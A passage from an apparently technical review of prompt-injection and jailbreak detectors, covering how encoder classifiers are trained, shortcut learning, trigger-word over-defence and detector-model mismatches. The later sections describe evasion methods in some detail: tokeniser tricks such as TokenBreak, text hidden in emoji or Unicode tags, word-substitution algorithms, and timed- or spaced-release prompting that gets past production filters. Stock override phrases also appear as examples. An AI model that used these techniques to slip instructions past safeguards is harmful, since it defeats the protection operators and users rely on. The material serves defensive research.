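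The same weakness appeared when Szczepaniak and colleagues replayed what an agent had read during tasks from AgentDojo. Without a defence, 34.3% of the attacks made the agent carry out the attacker's goal. With DeFuse set to allow 5% false positives, 3.0% would have succeeded, but with a target of 1%, 25.8% would have. DeFuse had given 4.5% of the harmless texts a score of at least 0.9999, so no threshold gave a false-positive rate near 1%, and the researchers' procedure chose one that gave 0.10%. The version they tested had an AUROC of 0.9994 on ordinary documents.

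DeFuse's main attraction is its speed. On a laptop, it took 1.16 milliseconds per short document, compared with about 31 for Prompt Guard 2, and it averaged under 10 milliseconds on 2,000-word documents.

### An LLM used as an embedder

The encoder that supplies a frozen embedding can also be a full LLM. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) protect an agent that analyses compiled programs. An attacker can hide text in a program that makes the agent misreport what the program does. Their detector passes the text extracted from a program through Qwen3-1.7B and averages its last layer's outputs into 2,048 numbers. A small neural network with three hidden layers, the only part that is trained, then converts these numbers into a probability of attack.

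This is one of the borderline cases, because the embedding model is an LLM but never writes a reply. The detector counts as separate because it protects a different model, Qwen3-8B. But the embedding model and Qwen3-8B come from the same family, so there is less assurance that they differ than there would be with an unrelated encoder.

On the test set, the detector had a recall of 100%, a precision of 83.3% and an accuracy of 97.6%. These ratios fit a test of about 41 texts with only five attacks, one false alarm and no misses, which is too small to estimate the true error rates well. In a more informative test, Crawford and McClure built 20 further attack programs and changed the style of brackets in the hidden text. A regular expression that looked for the original brackets caught none of the 20, although 8 still fooled the agent. The trained detector flagged all 20 when given the list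 of text strings in each program. When given reconstructed source code, it flagged 17 of the 24 functions that contained an attack.

### Encoders fine-tuned end to end

In an encoder classifier, training changes the embedding as well as the classifier on top. The software splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. A series of transformer layers then repeatedly updates every token's vector using the vectors of the others, so "ignore" ends up with one representation in a sentence about furniture and another in a sentence about a system prompt. The final vector **h** of a special token at the start stands for the whole text. An output layer turns it into one number per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

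**z** = W**h** + **c**, p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two labels, the probability of an attack is σ(z_attack − z_harmless). For example, logits of 2 for "attack" and −1 for "harmless" give σ(3), or about 0.95.

The loss is again cross-entropy, −log p(correct label), but the training algorithm propagates the error back through the encoder and adjusts the parameters in every layer. Pretraining has already given the encoder a good representation of ordinary language, so a few passes over the labelled data are enough. deepset used three passes for its detector. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a newer classifier built on DeBERTa, used six. It sorts prompts into 22 classes, and its loss adds a second cross-entropy term for four broader categories.

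Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, describes a further change to the loss. It builds on a quantity called energy, which for a text *x* is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Suppose a detector gives one harmless prompt logits of 8 and −8 and another logits of 2 and −2, where the first number is for "harmless". It classifies both correctly and gives the second a 98% probability of being harmless, but their energies are about −8 and −2. Meta penalises large negative energies on harmless prompts, which discourages extreme confidence about the particular harmless texts in the training data.

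Meta credits this loss for a large gain at strict thresholds. On its private benchmark of direct jailbreaks in English, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the 86M version, while AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. Meta says it built the benchmark from datasets it had not used in training, but outsiders cannot check this. Meta also expanded the training data between versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

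### The encoders in use

The best-known detectors of this type are close relatives. The details below come from the developers' own descriptions.

| Detector | Pretrained base | Stated size | Input limit | Stated training data | Stated latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | mDeBERTa-base | 86M (backbone) | 512 tokens | Open datasets of web text, prompts, injections and jailbreaks, plus synthetic injections and red-team data | 92.4 ms (A100, 512 tokens) |
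| Prompt Guard 2 22M | DeBERTa-xsmall | 22M (backbone) | 512 tokens | Same description | 19.3 ms (A100, 512 tokens) |
| Protect AI v2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | Not stated | 512 tokens in sample code | 22 public datasets, plus injections based on papers, competitions and user feedback | Not stated |
| deepset | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | Not stated | Split from a set of 662 prompts | Not stated |
| Semalith v1.4 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | 256 tokens | Prompts in 22 classes | 11.6 ms (RTX 4090) |

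The sizes are not directly comparable because Meta's 86 million parameters cover only the backbone, the layers that process the text. The full model has 278.8 million, according to Szczepaniak and colleagues, because its multilingual vocabulary needs a table of starting vectors for about 251,000 tokens. The "86M" detector is therefore larger than deepset's. The latencies can't be used to rank the products either, because they come from different hardware and text lengths. However, *Semalith v1.4* reports that the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 took 387.4 milliseconds on the same machine.

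All five are based on Microsoft's DeBERTa family, and three start from the same pretrained model. An operator who combines two of them gets labels and training data chosen by two developers, but much less variety in architecture than they might expect from the product names.

Their developers also define the task differently. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate injection label for embedded instructions in general, which Meta dropped as "too broad to be useful". Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* limits that detector to English injections and excludes jailbreaks. It also advises against scanning system prompts, which cause false positives, probably because they consist largely of instructions.

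Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting texts that exceed the input limit and scanning the segments in parallel. Sample code for the Protect AI detector instead cuts the text off at 512 tokens, so an operator who copies it unchanged will not scan anything after that point. Splitting again creates many chances for a false alarm, though far fewer with 512-token segments than with 15-word windows.

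### High accuracy on familiar data

Developers often report accuracies above 99% for trained detectors. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) took their attacks from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which people tried to make models output a set phrase. Their harmless texts were single sentences from the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. They pooled the attacks and harmless texts, trained on 80% and tested on the other 20%, which contained 20,043 texts of each kind.

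A random forest of 100 trees, using TF-IDF values for 1,000 words, reached 99.5% accuracy, missing 72 attacks and flagging 115 harmless sentences. Shaheer and colleagues call it their best model, but their LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, made fewer errors, 130 compared with the forest's 187. They acknowledge that the forest had more training data. Naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence, made 301 errors but still reached 99.2%.

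The task is probably easy, since such a simple method does so well. One class consists of people giving a model orders, and the other of Wikipedia sentences. The researchers removed one obvious clue by replacing the competition's target word with random strings, but "please" and "ignore" remained among the most common words in the attacks, and few Wikipedia sentences ask anyone to do anything. The harmless class contained no user requests, so the 115 false alarms can't be used to estimate how often the forest would flag an ordinary customer's request. Shaheer and colleagues say their attacks probably cover only eight types, because the competition had only eight relevant levels.

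When Szczepaniak and colleagues first built a test for fine-tuned encoders, the attacks were isolated sentences of about 20 words and the harmless texts were documents of about 120. They found that a classifier could reach near-perfect accuracy from length alone, so they rebuilt the test by inserting each attack in the middle of a harmless document. Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned on data built the same way, reached 94.1% on the new test.

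deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* describes a dataset of 263 injections and 399 legitimate questions and keyword searches. Early versions of deepset's detector missed injections that the developers had joined to a legitimate prompt, especially one the model had seen in training, so deepset added such combinations to the data. The model card for *deberta-v3-base-injection* reports an accuracy of 99.14%. deepset reports a single error, which implies a test set of 116 prompts and a 95% confidence interval from about 95% to just under 100%. The test is apparently the same one on which Munirathinam's rules missed nearly every attack, but the encoder had an advantage because it was trained on prompts from the same collection. In a comparison on AgentDojo by Meta, a competitor, deepset's detector prevented only 13.5% of attacks when its threshold was set to reduce the agent's usefulness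 by 3%.

Which of two encoders is better can depend on the metric, even when the test data resembles the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* fine-tuned DeBERTa and RoBERTa and tested both on such data. RoBERTa had the better overall result, with an accuracy of about 96%, but DeBERTa caught substantially more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

All these tests measure how well a detector performs on data similar to its training data. The results are useful to an operator whose traffic resembles that data, and they can reveal a detector that failed to learn. Protect AI also tested its detector on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. Accuracy was 95.25%, compared with 99.93% on the evaluation set used during development. Recall hardly changed, from 99.94% to 99.74%, but precision fell from 99.92% to 91.59%. These figures imply that about half the prompts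 in the second test were attacks and that the detector flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an application that receives 10,000 harmless prompts a day would raise more than 900 false alarms.

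## What trained detectors learn from their data

Shortcut learning is a likely reason for the Protect AI detector's false alarms on unfamiliar data. A classifier learns a shortcut when it tells two classes apart by a feature that happens to differ between them in the training data but does not define them.

A detector that learns to use wording as a shortcut for recognizing attacks can both flag harmless text and miss real attacks. Suppose a detector is trained on attacks from injection contests and harmless sentences from Wikipedia, and a furniture company writes to its customers, "We have corrected the leaflet, so please ignore previous instructions and follow the new diagram." The detector may flag this harmless notice because "ignore previous instructions" probably appeared only in attacks in its training data. The same detector may miss an email that politely asks an assistant to copy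 a report to an outside address, because nothing in the wording resembles the attacks it was trained on.

Words are only one kind of shortcut. The length of a text, its topic, its source and the position of a passage can all separate the classes in a badly balanced dataset. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the general condition with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If φ(x) is a surface feature of the prompt *x* and *z* is its label, they expect a shortcut when

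I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

In correctly labelled data, no feature can carry more information about the label than the intent behind the text, because the intent determines the label. But a word that occurs in every attack and in no harmless text carries just as much information and is much easier to compute. The training loss favours a classifier that detects intent over one that detects the word only if the data include harmless texts with the word or attacks without it.

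### Trigger words and over-defence

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term over-defence for the tendency to flag harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. In its example, a programmer asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. Protect AI's detector gives the word "ignore" an extremely high attention weight and labels the question an injection.

To measure over-defence, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts. They first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and computed the difference in rank:

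Δr(w) = R_harmless(w) − R_attack(w)

A word that ranks 40th in the attacks and 5,000th in the ordinary prompts scores 4,960. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words with no special link to attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini next wrote harmless prompts containing one, two or three trigger words, 113 of each, and the researchers checked them by hand.

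Each of the four open encoder classifiers tested wrongly flagged at least 40% of NotInject. NotInject is hard by design, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a detector would flag ordinary traffic.

Li and colleagues later tested five detectors on the prompts with three trigger words, then on the same prompts with those words deleted. FMOPS is an open detector built on the small encoder DistilBERT, and Lakera Guard is a commercial product.

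| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts with three trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the trigger words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, inserting a single trigger token increases false refusals by up to 50%. That overstates the result, because the prompts in the second column have three trigger words each and are different prompts from those in the first. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, although deleting words can leave a broken sentence. In that comparison, trigger words account for 30 percentage points of Protect AI's false positive rate and most of Prompt Guard 2's much lower rate.

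They made little difference to deepset's detector, which flagged nearly everything either way. Its harmless training examples were questions and keyword searches, so it may flag most other kinds of request. Lakera Guard's result is also odd, since Li and Liu found that it did well on NotInject. The product may have changed between the two tests.

Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), is a DeBERTa classifier. They first trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an injection, so any token that the classifier labelled an attack revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless prompts containing random combinations of these tokens, and added the prompts to the training data. They report an average accuracy of over 83% across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts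 and NotInject, 30.8% better than the next best open detector. WashU, where one of the labs behind PIGuard is based, says the detector also came first in a Mozilla AI test of open guardrails.

PIGuard did not train on NotInject, but the same language model wrote NotInject and a set of PIGuard's training prompts. It followed the same generation instructions for both, with one, two or three trigger words per prompt. PIGuard was therefore trained on this style of prompt and its competitors were not, so its lead on NotInject probably overstates its lead on harmless text from other sources.

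*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) reports the same problem with a logistic regression on word counts. Trained on LLMail-Inject, the email attack challenge, and BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, it wrongly flagged 65.2% of NotInject. When the threshold of a version trained only on LLMail-Inject was changed after training to flag about 5% of NotInject, that version caught only 36.9% of the BIPIA attacks. Adding some of the NotInject prompts to the combined training data lowered the false positive rate on the rest to 0.6%, while the F1 score on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730.

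That is a large improvement with little downside, but every prompt in NotInject is harmless and came from one generator, so the classifier may have learned to recognise NotInject prompts.

Hashmi and colleagues also read a sample of the false positives. About 30% were technical instructions, 26% were discussions of security or platforms, 20% used a trigger word in another sense and 16% were creative writing or roleplay. Trigger words with a second meaning thus caused fewer errors than text about instructions or security, which the detector misclassified as an attempt to give the model orders.

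### Position and topic

Li and colleagues tested two more shortcuts, but only on StruQ and SecAlign. Like trained detectors, these defences learn from collections of attacks, but they fine-tune the protected model to resist injections instead of using a separate detector.

To test position, the researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Llama 3 failed to answer 4% of the second questions without a defence and 90% with StruQ. With StruQ, it failed to answer only 6% of the first questions. Some of this difference may be the defence working as intended, because StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one field and treat a separate data field as content, and the Llama prompts placed the second question in a field marked as input.

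The Mistral prompts had no such division, yet refusals of the second question rose from 2.3% to 62.2% with StruQ and to 89.6% with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the training data, where the injected instruction tends to come late in the prompt. A separate detector trained on similar data could learn the same pattern, but they did not test one.

The evidence on topic is weaker. Llama 3's average accuracy on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after fine-tuning with StruQ. This is the largest average drop in the paper, although the abstract mentions drops of up to 40%. The test did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the fine-tuning could have reduced accuracy regardless of topic.

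### Holding out a whole dataset

A classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. Six of them contain only attacks and five only harmless texts, so the source alone determines the label in those 11 datasets. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

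An ordinary test split can't expose this shortcut, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin instead held out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912, which means the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scored higher than an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four LLMs, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

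To find out which features depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight after training without dataset *i*:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

If leaving out one dataset reduces a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.2, the feature's retention rⱼ is at most 0.1, and most of that weight came from the omitted dataset. By this measure, 28 to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap.

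Fomin's detectors are activation probes, so the exact figures do not apply to separate detectors. But the text itself differs between sources, so any classifier trained on the same pool could use those differences. Shortcuts are not responsible for the whole gap, since a dataset left out of training may also contain kinds of attacks that the others lack.

Hashmi and colleagues show this more directly. They took 500 attacks from the email challenge and replaced three strings specific to it: the target's address, the name of the email tool and the word "confirmation". Attackers outside the challenge would have no reason to use those strings. Replacing them reduced recall from 82.4% to 55.4% for the version of the detector that used only text and rules.

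Held-out datasets are not necessarily a good test of injection detection. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) kept nine datasets out of training and removed duplicates within and between datasets. But the held-out attacks came from collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and there were only 376 of them, compared with 10,327 harmless prompts.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* included injections. The researchers trained several detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and deepset's injection data. They then tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three outside sets, and tested Protect AI's detector as downloaded. These are the recalls at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over three random splits of the training data:

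| Test set | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Protect AI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 62.5% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful requests, with ordinary instructions as harmless texts | 27.8% | 58.3% | 52.2% | 20.6% |
| Injections, with NotInject as harmless texts | 54.5% | 34.8% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire, a larger injection benchmark | 15.5% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 33.3% |

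No detector is best in every row. RoBERTa and DeBERTa lose about two thirds of their recall between the first row and the last. Protect AI's detector does best on Qualifire and catches almost nothing when NotInject supplies the harmless texts. Its result in the second row is less of a failure because Protect AI did not build it to catch jailbreaks or harmful requests.

Even these recalls are optimistic, because the researchers took them from each test set's own curve, while an operator has to fix the threshold in advance. With thresholds fixed on validation data, DeBERTa's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless texts) was 0.93 on familiar sources and 0.75, 0.73 and 0.64 on the outside sets.

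In the third row, word counts did well, but adding hand-written flags for phrases such as attempts to override instructions cut their recall from 54.5% to 4.7%. The same flags had slightly raised recall on familiar data. DeBERTa's 60.0% is an average with a standard deviation of 37 points, so a different random sample from the same small collection could produce a very different detector.

Published detectors can do even worse at a strict threshold. Hashmi and colleagues tested five, including Protect AI's and deepset's, with thresholds set so that each flagged under 4% of the prompts in NotInject. All five missed every attack in a set of agent injections from NVIDIA, and only deepset's detector caught any in BIPIA, with an F1 of 0.013. Hashmi and colleagues' own framework caught 2.3% of the NVIDIA attacks.

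*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a larger drop for guard models, which are LLMs rather than encoders. Young tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for a version of IBM's Granite Guardian.

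The two groups of prompts are not directly comparable, because Young's totals imply that about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A model that lets nearly everything through would therefore score much higher on the public group. This explains the whole 26-point gap of Llama Guard 3 8B, which by the same arithmetic caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. It does not explain the gap of Qwen3Guard, which caught around 90% of the public harmful prompts and 29% to 36% of the new ones.

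Young suggests that models may have trained on the public prompts, but says the data cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, because many present a harmful request as business or research.

### Who trained on what

If detectors learn shortcuts from their data, those trained on the same data may learn the same shortcuts. It therefore matters which corpora each developer used, but most developers do not fully disclose this.

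| Detector | Training data, as described |
|---|---|
| deepset | A public set of 662 prompts |
| FMOPS | The same set, according to Li and colleagues |
| RoBERTa and DeBERTa in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* | AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset's set |
| PIGuard | 20 open datasets, including Alpaca, Safeguard-Injection and TaskTracker, plus generated prompts |
| Protect AI v2 | 22 public datasets, plus other injections |
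| Prompt Guard 2 | Open datasets, plus synthetic and red-team data |
| Hashmi and colleagues' framework | LLMail-Inject, BIPIA and NotInject |

The clearest overlap is deepset's dataset, which appears in the first three rows, though its use by FMOPS is less certain. Li and Liu wrote in 2024 that neither deepset nor FMOPS had disclosed its training data. deepset's own account contradicts this for deepset, but the claim that FMOPS used the dataset rests on Li and colleagues.

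Any further overlap has to be inferred. Protect AI and PIGuard's developers each collected about twenty public datasets, and Meta also used open data. Few public collections of injections exist, so these detectors probably share some of them, but the descriptions above do not show how many. Comparing dataset names would not settle the number, because some datasets contain material from others. Fomin, for example, merged two collections from password-guessing games because they used identical system prompts.

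Two detectors trained on the same corpus learn from the same labels, including the wrong ones, and neither sees an example of an attack that the corpus lacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how detectors behave when attacks change, describes deepset's dataset as direct injections in standalone prompts. A detector trained only on that dataset gets no practice at finding an instruction inside a long document, whichever encoder it uses. Separately trained detectors may still differ in encoder and settings, so they will not make identical errors even when they share a corpus.

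The results for deepset and FMOPS are consistent with this. Deepset uses DeBERTa and FMOPS uses DistilBERT, yet they flagged 65.9% and 65.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, and 87.6% and 86.7% of harmless prompts with three trigger words. The two detectors may not have flagged the same prompts, though, and deleting the trigger words lowered FMOPS's rate by 8 points but deepset's by only 1.

Detectors trained on separate corpora can still learn the same shortcuts. People who write injections reuse the same phrases, so two classifiers trained on collections with no prompt in common can both learn that "ignore" means an attack.

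## When the detector and the protected model read a text differently

Differences between a detector and the protected model can help, because an attack that works on one may fail on the other. But they can also let an attacker hide instructions in text that the protected model can interpret and the detector cannot.

Both programs convert a text *x* into an internal form before doing anything else with it. Call that form D(x) for the detector and M(x) for the protected model. Suppose that for an attack *x* and a harmless text *x′*

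D(x) = D(x′) but M(x) ≠ M(x′)

If two different texts become the same input after the detector's preprocessing, the detector has to give them the same score, whatever its training data or threshold, while the protected model can respond to them differently. For example, a detector that discards everything after the first page can't distinguish two long documents that differ only in the last paragraph. More often the mismatch is partial, and the detector's input keeps some trace of the attack that looks nothing like the attacks in its training data.

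### An older case from network security

Network security had this problem long before LLMs. A network intrusion detection system examines a copy of the traffic to the computers it protects and looks for known attack strings. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that the detection system and a protected computer could reconstruct different messages from the same traffic.

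Large messages travel in fragments, which the receiving computer reassembles. If two fragments overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and 4.4BSD let newer data overwrite it in some cases. A monitor that followed one rule would therefore reassemble the wrong message if the receiving computer followed the other.

Ptacek and Newsham distinguish two kinds of mismatch. In an insertion, the monitor accepts data that the computer rejects, so harmless filler can break up the attack string in the monitor's version. In an evasion, the computer accepts data that the monitor rejects. Making a monitor stricter reduces insertions but can create evasions.

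All four of the popular products tested recognised a standard attack sent in the ordinary way, but none recognised it in any of the fragmentation tests. RealSecure and NFR accepted invalid data in all three insertion tests. SessionWall-3 correctly rejected it in all three, but missed an attack string in the opening packet of a connection, which RealSecure and NFR both caught.

Some of these errors were easy to fix, such as failing to verify checksums. Others came from ambiguous traffic, such as overlapping packet fragments, which a network monitor can't resolve correctly without knowing which operating system the receiver runs. The monitor also has to reproduce the work of every computer it watches, so it can run out of memory or processing time before they do. A text detector has both problems, because it needs to know how the protected model will interpret a text and usually has far less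 computing power than that model.

### Tokenisers, characters and encodings

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The detector and the protected model usually have different tokenisers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of text-to-image systems, describes a filter whose tokeniser replaces a whole word with an "unknown" token if the word contains certain look-alike letters. The image generator's tokeniser works on bytes, so it keeps usable pieces of the same word. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that invisible characters can also produce unknown or wrong tokens in systems that check factual claims.

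A change in spacing can affect some classifiers more than others. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of hate-speech detection, argued that removing the space between two words should hurt a word-based classifier most, because it replaces two familiar words with one unfamiliar one. A character-based classifier loses only the space. Guard models, which are LLMs that judge whether text is safe, have a related weakness. In *Emoji Attack* (2024), splitting words into different tokens changed their verdicts.

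In 2025, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer published an attack called TokenBreak. It makes small spelling changes that cause a classifier's tokeniser to split a telltale word into misleading pieces, while an LLM or a human reader can still understand the word. The attack worked on classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, but not on those based on DeBERTa-v3, because they use a different type of tokeniser.

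Developers usually handle unusual characters with Unicode normalisation, which converts some variants, such as full-width letters, to their ordinary equivalents. It does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, so developers also need a table of look-alikes and a rule for removing invisible characters. Each step can damage harmless text. Persian and several Indian languages use invisible joining characters, and removing accents turns some words into others. If only the detector receives the cleaned text, it and the protected model still read different inputs. Giving the cleaned text to both removes that mismatch but changes what the user wrote.

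Encodings such as ciphers are harder to clean up, because a program can undo only those its developer anticipated. *Broken-Token* (2025) instead uses the number of characters per token as a sign that a text is encoded. Common tokenisers represent ordinary words with a few long tokens but split enciphered text into many short ones. If 60 characters of ordinary prose take 15 tokens and the same prose in cipher takes 30, the ratio falls from 4 to 2. The test takes almost no computation, but like perplexity it measures only how unusual a text looks. Serial numbers, or text in a language that the tokeniser covers poorly, could presumably have the same ratio as a cipher.

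A similar gap appears when a detector covers only English, as Protect AI's does, but the protected model also follows instructions in other languages. A multilingual encoder narrows this gap but needs a much larger vocabulary.

### Six detectors and twenty ways to alter a prompt

In the broadest test of altered prompts, *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered each of 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks in twenty ways. Twelve of these change characters, for example by swapping letters for digits or look-alikes, reversing the text, or hiding it inside emoji or invisible Unicode tags. The other eight are published algorithms that mostly change words. Such an algorithm ranks a prompt's words by their influence on the detector's decision, then replaces or misspells the most influential ones until the detector lets the prompt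 through.

Five of the detectors were open models that returned a confidence score. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, returned only a label. Vijil's detector is a fine-tuned encoder, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard is a random forest on frozen embeddings. These are the shares of attacks that each detector missed, averaged over the techniques:

| Detector | Injections: unaltered | Characters changed | Words changed | Jailbreaks: unaltered | Characters changed | Words changed |
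|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% | 10.3% | 60.2% | 13.0% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 51.4% | 24.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.8% | 20.3% | 67.9% | – | – | – |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 73.1% | 12.7% |
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% | 0% | 91.7% | 35.6% |
| NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 12.8% | 72.5% | 65.2% |

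The paper calls the miss rates for altered prompts "attack success rates", but its definition includes prompts that the detector would have missed anyway. Protect AI's first version is the clearest case. It missed 77.3% of the injections with changed characters, but it had already missed 61.7% without any changes. Meta's detector went from missing almost nothing to missing 70.4%, so the alterations account for nearly all of its failures. (The unaltered rates for injections fit a set of 650 prompts from which the researchers had not yet removed the jailbreaks, so these comparisons are approximate.)

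The two versions of Protect AI's detector start from the same pretrained model, so the tokeniser can't be why one did so much better than the other against changed characters, and training is the more likely reason. The second version had serious trouble only with text hidden in emoji and in Unicode tags. If those two techniques succeeded nearly every time, the other ten succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. That is less than the detector's miss rate on unaltered injections, probably because the odd characters raised the injection score it gave the text.

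Meta's detector missed most injections with changed characters but few with changed words, while the second version of Protect AI's detector did the reverse. Both belong to the DeBERTa family, so detectors with similar architectures can still differ greatly in which kinds of alteration they miss.

Evasion rates also varied by technique. Hiding text in emoji evaded every detector every time, and hiding it in Unicode tags got 90.2% of injections and 81.8% of jailbreaks past the detectors. Randomly deleting characters was the least effective, with 26.8% of injections and 8.0% of jailbreaks evading detection.

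Hackett and colleagues checked whether the altered prompts still worked but report no success rate, and they call for more rigorous measurement. That matters because altering a prompt can change what it asks for. In one of their examples, a word-level algorithm changed a request for "sensitive information" about a patient into one for "specific information".

They also tried using an open detector to improve attacks on Azure's closed one. They ranked the words with Protect AI's second version, which returns a confidence score, then tested the altered prompts on Azure. The average miss rate over the eight algorithms rose from 63.8% to 70.0% for injections, and seven of the eight improved. For jailbreaks it rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. The largest gain reported there, 33%, is an increase from 9 missed prompts to 12. So the rankings carried over for injections, by a modest amount, and the evidence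 for jailbreaks is too thin to support a conclusion. (Why two detectors would rely on the same words is a question about transfer.)

Hackett and colleagues disclosed the techniques to the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, and the vendors all agreed to publication, but the paper describes no fixes. Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the version they tested, describes a modified tokenisation meant to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. This addresses some of the twelve character techniques, but the new version performed poorly in a later test on encoded text.

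### Length limits and missing context

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran that later test in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*. Their attacks hide a request so that the protected model can recover it with some work but a small detector, they argue, lacks the resources to do so. A timed-release attack takes many steps of reasoning to undo. A spaced-release attack expands the request until it no longer fits in the detector's input window.

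Windowing lets the detector scan the whole text in segments, but the detector could still miss a spaced-release attack, because each segment would contain at most a small part of the hidden request. These attacks generally needed at least 10,000 tokens to succeed against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is about 20 segments of 512 tokens, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

Detectors may also not see the whole conversation. Fairoze and colleagues note that input filters typically examine only the user's new messages. In their attack, the request first appears in plain words in the model's reply, and the user's next message only refers to it. Other attacks escalate gradually over many messages, each of which may look harmless. A detector could examine the whole conversation, including the model's replies, but it would then depend on the protected model's outputs and no longer be separate in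 the sense used here. It would also have to process more text with every turn.

### Hiding a request in a puzzle

Fairoze and colleagues tried the timed-release attack with twelve harmful requests on four chat services, which ran 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The attack succeeded with all twelve on Google Gemini, DeepSeek Chat and xAI's Grok, and with eleven on Mistral's Le Chat.

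The best evidence that the puzzle made the difference comes from Gemini and DeepSeek, which rejected every request sent with an ordinary jailbreak. Ordinary jailbreaks already succeeded 92% of the time on Grok and Le Chat, though the Grok figure includes cases where the content appeared only in the visible reasoning. The researchers could not inspect the filters on any of these services, and inferred that they existed from company documentation and the rejections. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack, often by producing harmful text and then removing it, which suggests that they also filter outputs.

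To look at detectors directly, the researchers ran 14 open ones on 4,000 prompts for each type of attack. These are some of the mean scores, on a scale where 1 means certainly malicious:

| Detector | Timed release | Spaced release | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 52 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.21 | 0.12 | 277 ms |
| Protect AI | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5 ms |
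| PIGuard | 0.96 | 0.26 | 6 ms |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1,463 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3,486 ms |

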